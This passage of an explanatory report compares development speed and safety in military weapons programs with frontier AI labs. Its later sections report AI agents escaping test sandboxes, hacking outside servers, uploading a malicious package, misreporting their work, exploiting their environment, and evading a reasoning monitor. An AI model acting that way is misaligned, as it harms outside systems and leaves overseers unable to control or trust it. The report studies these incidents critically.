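A better study would take every military aircraft that entered service since about 1980 and compare how long each took to develop with its rate of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours over its first ten years in service. It would have to adjust for mission and number of engines. The military also classes accidents partly by the cost of the damage, so the same hard landing can count as serious for an expensive aircraft and minor for a cheap one. With only 30 types of aircraft, the correlation would have to be at least 0.36 to reach the usual level of statistical significance, so a modest effect of development time could easily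 go undetected.

### Programs meant to take five years

Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in a 2015 law to let the services prototype or field a system within five years, with fewer of the usual steps. By July 2026 the Pentagon planned to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its largest middle-tier programs.

Many middle-tier programs began with technology that was not ready. Engineers rate technology maturity on a scale from 1 to 9, and GAO generally regards a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with several immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Eight of the 18 were still in the middle tier in 2026, and seven of those still had immature technology.

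The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber started in the middle tier, and the Air Force now expects the first usable aircraft to take 14 years in total. The Army's XM30 fighting vehicle program ran for seven years before it listed the technologies it depended on. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, entered the route for rapid fielding with all its critical technologies at level 7 or higher, and it moved to full-rate production within five years.

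Dwyer warned in 2020 that a typical major program could not meet a five-year limit unless it attempted less. The record since then supports her, but it provides little evidence about safety, because late delivery of a missile is not itself a safety failure. Safety could suffer if a service dropped tests to meet the five-year deadline. It may be acceptable for some of these programs to field nothing. The Pentagon has been using the middle tier to develop new technology because it has no good alternative, and a prototype is useful if it shows that an idea does not work. GAO wants immature technologies developed separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

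Slow programs can also fail. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion developing a control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling the program. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two after years of design changes.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, examines how the services are carrying out the 2025 reforms. The services now plan to manage related weapons as a group, under a portfolio manager. GAO found that they were hesitant to let these managers make trade-offs freely, and that their plans made too little use of iterative development, in which engineers build, test and improve a product in short cycles. It recommended changes that would give the managers more power. This would probably save time, but managers could drop protective features as well as useless ones, so the change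 would be safer if someone else could refuse such cuts, as in the Navy's certification of submarines.

### Three weapons with different schedules

The V-22 Osprey, the F-35 fighter and the MRAP armored vehicle cover nearly the whole range of speeds.

| | V-22 Osprey | F-35 | MRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program start | 1981 | 2001 | Late 2006 |
| First declared ready, or in wide use | 2007 | 2015 | Late 2007 |
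| Technology | Largely new | Largely new | Mostly existing designs |
| Main safety problem | Crashes before and after entering service | Faults in aircraft already delivered | Rollovers |

If more time reliably made weapons safer, the Osprey should have the best record of the three.

### The Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* counts 65 deaths up to July 2025, 30 before the aircraft entered service in 2007 and 35 afterwards.

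The worst crash killed 19 Marines at Marana, Arizona, in April 2000, during operational testing. The pilots descended too quickly at low forward speed, and one rotor lost lift in its own turbulence. Engineers had known about this danger and had planned to test such descents under 103 sets of conditions, but the program reduced the plan to 49 to save time and money, and test pilots flew only 33. The Osprey program was nearly twenty years old by the time of the crash, but it had still hurried an important test.

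Another crash that December killed four more Marines, after a hydraulic leak and a software fault combined. The Pentagon stopped flights for about 17 months while engineers redesigned parts of the aircraft. After flights resumed in 2002, test pilots thoroughly explored fast descents. Nobody else died in an Osprey before it entered service. The redesign and these tests probably improved safety more than most of the earlier years of development did.

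Four more fatal Osprey crashes have killed 20 people since 2022. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) covers two official reviews of the aircraft. The Navy's review found that failed materials had caused or contributed to seven of 12 major accidents since 2022. According to the reviews, the office that manages the Osprey for all the services had not dealt adequately with lingering risks, and the repairs will take at least a decade.

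People disagree about whether the Osprey is unusually dangerous, partly because they count different accidents. SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), which defends the aircraft, counts Class A mishaps, the most serious kind. From 2015 to 2024, the Marine Corps version had 2.56 of these per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the Marine Corps average of 2.67. That average includes Ospreys, which makes the gap between them and other Marine aircraft hard to judge.

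GAO also counted Class B accidents, which include those with at least $600,000 of damage. By this measure, the Marine Corps rate rose 62 percent, from 8.58 per 100,000 hours in 2015–2022 to 13.93 in the next two years. The Air Force's average in the earlier period was much higher, at 50.58, or about one serious accident every 2,000 hours. The Air Force has far fewer Ospreys and uses them for special operations.

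The recent increase could be partly bad luck. GAO counted 18 serious accidents in the two years, with annual rates 36 to 88 percent above the services' earlier averages. The earlier rates would have produced about 10 to 13 accidents. The chance of 18 or more is about 12 percent at the top of that range and 1 percent at the bottom. GAO also studied this period after its crashes had already attracted attention.

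Accident rates per hour also leave out how many people are aboard. An Osprey can carry 24 troops, so a crash can kill many more people than a fighter crash.

Longer development would have been very unlikely to reveal one of the Osprey's most serious faults, which is that tiny impurities in the steel can make its gears crack. According to The Air Current, a Navy assessment from December 2024 estimated that purer steel would cut these failures by 85 percent. Even then, the expected rate of catastrophic failure would stay above one per million flight hours. If the impurities account for all of that remaining risk, the present rate must be above one per 150,000 hours. A 5,000-hour test program would have only about a 3 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 150,000 hours, and doubling the testing would raise the chance to only about 6 percent. Inspecting the steel more closely or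 acting quickly on the first cracked gears would have been a better use of effort than delaying entry into service.

### The F-35

The F-35 is the best-known recent case of concurrency, the overlap of development and production. Lockheed Martin won the development contract in 2001. The first aircraft flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft the next year. The Marine Corps declared its F-35s ready for combat in 2015, but formal operational testing did not begin until 2018. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, Lockheed had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft.

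Concurrency, or starting production before testing is finished, is a bet that testing will find only small problems. Suppose a factory builds 50 aircraft a year, and after four years a test reveals a fault that costs $2 million per aircraft to fix. The military then has to spend $400 million fixing the 200 aircraft already built. If the test had come before production, only the drawings would have needed changing. In return for the extra expense, the military has had the use of those aircraft for up to four years. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting chief buyer, called the early start of F-35 production "acquisition malpractice", and by 2013 the Pentagon expected to spend about $1.7 billion reworking early F-35s.

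Pilots also fly with the faults until mechanics repair them. In 2015 tests showed that the F-35's ejection seat could break a light pilot's neck. The services barred anyone under 136 pounds from flying the aircraft until engineers changed the seat and helmet. In 2014 an F-35's engine caught fire just before takeoff in Florida. The pilot escaped, and the military briefly grounded the fleet.

When the worldwide F-35 fleet passed a million flight hours in 2025, only one pilot had died in a crash, a Japanese officer who probably became disoriented at night in 2019. A fair comparison with the Osprey would use destroyed aircraft per flight hour rather than deaths, because an F-35 carries only one person, who has an ejection seat. Still, the F-35 is some evidence that a program can begin production recklessly early without killing many people, if it keeps testing and the services ground or restrict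 aircraft when a test goes badly.

Even with concurrency, the F-35 took almost 14 years to go from the contract to the first combat-ready squadron. *Nautilus*, another concurrent program, took less than half as long, but Rickover tested a full reactor prototype on land before the submarine went to sea.

### The MRAP

Mine-resistant ambush protected (MRAP) vehicles are heavy trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast from a bomb under the road. Marines in Iraq urgently requested more than 1,000 of them in February 2005, but the request made no progress for well over a year. In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. Within months factories were building more than 1,000 a month, and the military eventually bought about 27,000.

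The Pentagon could move this fast because much of the engineering already existed. South Africa had used similar vehicles for decades. Tate lists the MRAP as an example of an existing system that the military can buy quickly. The MRAP is much weaker evidence of how fast the Pentagon could safely develop something new.

The trucks were tall and heavy, and they often tipped over on narrow roads and soft ground. Between November 2007 and June 2008, nearly 40 of 66 MRAP accidents involved a rollover. Several soldiers drowned when their trucks rolled into canals. More testing on roads like those in Iraq and Afghanistan would probably have revealed how unstable the trucks were. The Pentagon trained drivers to escape overturned trucks, fitted better suspension to many trucks, and bought a lighter version for Afghanistan in 2009.

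Whether waiting would have been better depends on how many lives the MRAPs saved in the meantime. If they prevented ten bomb deaths a month and rollovers caused one, a six-month delay to improve the suspension would have prevented six rollover deaths but allowed 60 bomb deaths. Sending the trucks at once and improving them later is better as long as they prevent more deaths than they cause.

Estimates of the lives MRAPs saved are much disputed. In 2011 Pentagon officials put the number as high as 40,000, which is hard to believe because only about 6,000 American troops had died from all causes in both wars by then. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared Army units as they received different vehicles. They found that replacing lightly armored trucks with moderately armored ones saved lives, but replacing those with MRAPs made little further difference. Commanders may have sent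 MRAPs first to the units on the most dangerous roads, which would make the vehicles look less useful than they were. If Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, the rush to field MRAPs added little protection to weigh against the harm from rollovers.

The MRAP is also the best example of a harmful delay among the three. Troops went without the vehicles for two years after the Marines first requested them, and that period included almost no testing that could have made the vehicles safer.

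### Does operational testing cause much delay?

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) attributes late weapons to program managers' optimistic initial assumptions about performance, which testing later shows to be wrong. Managers often blame the testing itself. GAO calls testing "the canary in the coal mine" because it reveals problems that already exist. A three-month trial may reveal a fault that takes two years to fix, but canceling the trial would leave the fault in the weapon.

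The Pentagon runs developmental tests to help engineers improve a design and live-fire tests to show what happens when an enemy hits the weapon. It also runs operational tests with ordinary troops, which can uncover problems that expert test pilots avoid. At the end of 2020, after most of the F-35's operational test flights, the Pentagon's test office still listed 871 unresolved faults, ten in the most serious category. Most of the rest were minor, so the number of faults is a poor measure of danger.

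The Marana crash shows the danger of skipping developmental tests and leaving ordinary crews to discover an aircraft's limits. It would have been safer for test pilots to explore fast descents first, at high altitude and without passengers.

Testing can still cause avoidable delay if it comes too late. If testers first see a weapon after production has begun, every fault is expensive to correct. GAO wants testers to help plan a program from the start and to test the design repeatedly as it develops. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. Earlier testing could make a program both faster and safer, although it would not remove the need for a final trial with ordinary troops.

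### Cuts to the test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these trials. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The services run most of the tests, but the office must approve the operational test plans for major programs. It cannot stop a purchase, so it is only partly an independent safety authority.

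On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or that the law did not require. The Pentagon's justification was that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons, and that cutting them would save more than $300 million a year. An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorized civilian positions, which add up as follows:

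| Civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Four teams that oversee weapons | 62 | 17 | 28 |

The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, each position on the four teams now covers about six programs, up from about four before the cuts. The land warfare team shrank the most, from 19 positions to five.

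Officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. A pause in a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, quotes a warning about "undocumented shortfalls" in how well weapons work and survive attack. Troops can often work around a known fault, as lightweight pilots of the F-35 did by not flying, but they can't do this if nobody has recorded the fault.

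These officers have an interest in keeping their office large, and GAO did not identify any accident that the cuts had caused. Such an accident would be surprising after only a year, because most of the affected weapons are not yet in wide use. Some of the work the office gave up may have been redundant, as the Pentagon says. But restoring half of the lost positions on the space and strategic warfare team within seven months suggests that the first cut went too far.

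The officers also worried that the services might use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. That would remove independent checks from the programs with the tightest deadlines, nearly half of which began with immature technology. The November 2025 overhaul added an order to reduce oversight of testing across the department. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the test office to oversee middle-tier programs. In June 2026, a year after the cuts, the test office was still analyzing whether it had enough staff for its work.

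## Frontier AI development: how far the evidence applies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, build most of these models and release new ones every few months. Some people want a government, or several governments together, to run this work, partly because they expect a state project to be more careful. Others think a state project would be slow and secretive, or that rivalry between countries would rush it.

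### Proposals for a single project

In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The proposal puts caution ahead of speed, since a developer with no rivals would have little reason to hurry. Hausenloy and his co-authors did not try to show that governments would agree to the ban.

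Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to take charge of frontier AI development. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that start-ups could not protect their models from foreign spies, and that such a powerful technology needed a proper chain of command. He wanted the United States to build a large enough lead that it could give up part of that lead to work on safety. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cared more about speed. Its 2024 report recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

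Critics doubt that a state project would be less rushed than the companies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argued that rival countries would not accept an American bid for dominance and might sabotage it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), thought merging the Western projects would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China. They also worried that it would give too few people too much power.

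The historical evidence on government programs is mixed. The US Navy's submarine safety program shows that a government can give officials the power to delay its own work. But rivalry between governments pushed Windscale's managers to raise output and kept armed bombers in the air, and secrecy hid Soviet criticality accidents for decades. A government that built AI would also be regulating itself, as the US Energy Department largely does with its weapons plants.

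### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the worry about rivalry mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team in their model has a fixed capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s builds the first powerful AI and avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

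Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The team behind has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than:

s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

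With full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster, and one who is 0.2 ahead accepts an 80 percent chance. If enmity falls by half, the leader who is 0.2 ahead accepts a 60 percent chance.

In this model, knowing more about the competition increases the risk. Suppose two bitter enemies each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety. If each knows both capabilities, the average risk is about 42 percent, because some of the races are close. The model leaves out the harm that secrecy does by hiding accidents.

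Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that one winner takes everything, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that safety always costs speed. The last assumption is doubtful because, in the simulation by Leveson's group, pressure that displaced safety work saved almost no time. If AI development is similar, a team gains little by neglecting safety, but it may still do so if its managers believe it helps.

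The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues changed another assumption in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, the race has many steps, and teams copy whichever strategy has done best. Skipping precautions makes a team k times as fast but brings a chance r of losing everything it has won. When the prize is close, precautions benefit the teams as a group if r is above 1 − 1/k, but teams adopt them on their own only if r is above 1 − 1/(3k). For k = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between those thresholds, competition produces too little caution and regulation would help. When the prize is far away, teams can be more cautious than is best for the group.

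Competition does not always make teams reckless, and its effect depends largely on how soon they expect someone to win. But Han's model includes only the developers' own losses. If an accident also hurts other people, precautions are worth taking even when the risk of an accident is much lower.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack computers. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

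OpenAI announced its response to the attack on August 18. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. The company said it also paused because an unreleased model, Astra, seemed able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI's internal policy had already committed it to pausing at that point, and it had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

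OpenAI spent the time cutting test environments off from the internet and extending its monitoring. The new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest training run on August 28. It released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it decided that the model might be that dangerous.

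The release was quick, but OpenAI had some evidence to support it. It built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Astra never tried to, while an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried in 56 percent of runs.

The first pause did not fix everything. On September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the mechanism for stopping the model also failed.

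OpenAI set out its new rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarizes. OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to break out of the test environments. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output also stops if that system goes down, much as the weak link in a nuclear bomb disables the bomb in a fire. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before the public can.

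OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission. The cancellation is better evidence of caution than either pause, because no escape or attack had forced it. OpenAI also lost fairly little by cancelling, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by mid-November.

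### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in an assessment published in September 2026. In four cases, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine and that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

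In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

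Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing a task. It searched the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this serious, partly because it had never tested the models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

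### Is haste shown or only suspected?

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

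Some facts fit the accusation. OpenAI has acknowledged that early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and that its monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. A company in a hurry might leave such gaps to save computing power. But OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, so it may have misjudged the risk instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points to another cause, training that had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. More time would have prevented that only if someone had used it to check what the training rewarded.

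The case that haste caused the incidents is even weaker at Anthropic. A team can misconfigure a test at any pace, and nothing in the company's account shows anyone skipping a check to meet a deadline. Anthropic does admit that haste affected its own investigation. It first called the incidents closer to operational failures, and later said that its wish to disclose them quickly had limited that analysis.

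The number of tests may matter more than haste. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory that ran 500 such tests a year would wait decades for its first incident, while one that ran hundreds of thousands would have several, even if each test were equally safe.

For *Challenger* and the Osprey, there are records of managers overruling an objection or cutting a test. Nobody has published a similar record for these AI incidents. The California lawsuit might produce one. So might an investigation of Anthropic's incidents by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has access to Anthropic's staff for this work. Even then, there is no slow frontier developer to compare these companies with. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing, so whatever pressure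 exists may affect the whole industry.

### Five points of comparison

Frontier AI development resembles Starship's test flights in some respects, because engineers can learn from a loss, but in others it is closer to a submarine program, where they have to prevent even the first loss.

| | Starship test without a crew | US Navy submarine | Frontier AI in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see the failure? | Usually within seconds | Often beforehand, from inspections | Sometimes only months later |
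| Is the harm limited? | Mostly, if airspace is clear | To the ship and crew, unless the reactor leaks | So far, but with no known upper limit |
| Can anyone undo it? | The company builds another rocket | No, if the crew dies | Partly |
| Who outside the project can stop it? | The Federal Aviation Administration | A separate safety office and technical authorities | Mainly the courts |
| How long do corrections take? | Weeks or months | As long as the Navy keeps it in port | Days or weeks so far |

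Developers can be slow to notice incidents even though AI systems record nearly everything they do. Such complete records would be valuable to a crash investigator, but they are of little use until someone knows what to look for. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

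Developers can still learn from small failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by employees exposed kinds of misbehavior that the company's tests had missed. The company suspended access and built new tests based on that misbehavior. This is close to the advice to seek small losses, and it worked because few people were using the model.

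The known harm has been modest, consisting of break-ins, stolen data and deleted records. Containment had already failed in these cases, so the damage was limited mainly by the goals the models were pursuing. Anthropic's models stuck to their exercises and never tried to hide what they had done. A model with the same access and a more harmful goal could have done much more damage.

Developers can halt a training run or withdraw a model that runs only on their own computers, but they cannot recover data that an agent has sent elsewhere. If someone publishes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer cannot recall the copies.

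Independent authority is the weakest point. OpenAI conducts its own reviews, and California's AI law did not require it to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a group of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were safe. The demand was not an order. METR can investigate Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas the Navy's submarine safety office does not need such consent.

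The time a developer has to correct faults depends on its rivals as well as its engineers. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause in certain circumstances, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while others raced, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

The argument can be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose a careful company has an 80 percent chance of building a very powerful AI first, and the risk of disaster is 5 percent if it does and 20 percent if its rival does. The total risk is 8 percent. A pause that halves the careful company's risk but cuts its chance of being first to 60 percent raises the total to 9.5 percent. If its chance fell only to 70 percent, the pause would lower the total to 7.75 percent. A company making this argument also benefits from not pausing, so outsiders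 should ask to see its estimates.

A joint pause would avoid the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea with staff in September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI has since called for collective action by the companies and government measures to monitor it.

### Where the comparison fails

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing. A country that steals the plans for a plutonium plant still has to build the plant, but a thief who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run it. A careful developer with poor security may therefore supply a careless one. Every copy also has the same faults. If a model goes badly wrong in one task out of 100,000 and people give it a million tasks a day, it will do so about ten times a day. But a developer that runs the model itself can correct every copy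 at once, whereas the Air Force has to change the gears in its Ospreys one aircraft at a time.

AI models also change too fast to build up a long safety record. The current version of Falcon 9 has flown 651 times, but a frontier model may have a successor within months, and the successor can be worse. GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's tests of whether it respected limits, but the next version did worse. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for a structured safety argument before any frontier training run continues, but concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

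Testing may also change how an AI model behaves, whereas a booster seal stiffens in the cold whether or not anyone is testing it. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a real simulation and found that two newer models did serious harm in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show what they would do on the real internet.

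The largest difference from the earlier programs may be that AI now does part of the work of developing and checking AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and EconoTimes reports that the company has placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" tier for AI self-improvement. If AI made all research three times as fast, a one-month pause could allow three months' worth of safety work, but a rival that did not pause would gain three months' worth of progress. The 32 months that NASA halted shuttle flights after *Challenger* would then be a poor guide to how long an AI developer needs.

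That extra safety work is useful only if the models doing it are reliable and fail independently of the ones they check. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor, a model that reads another model's reasoning, on the company's past incidents. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.
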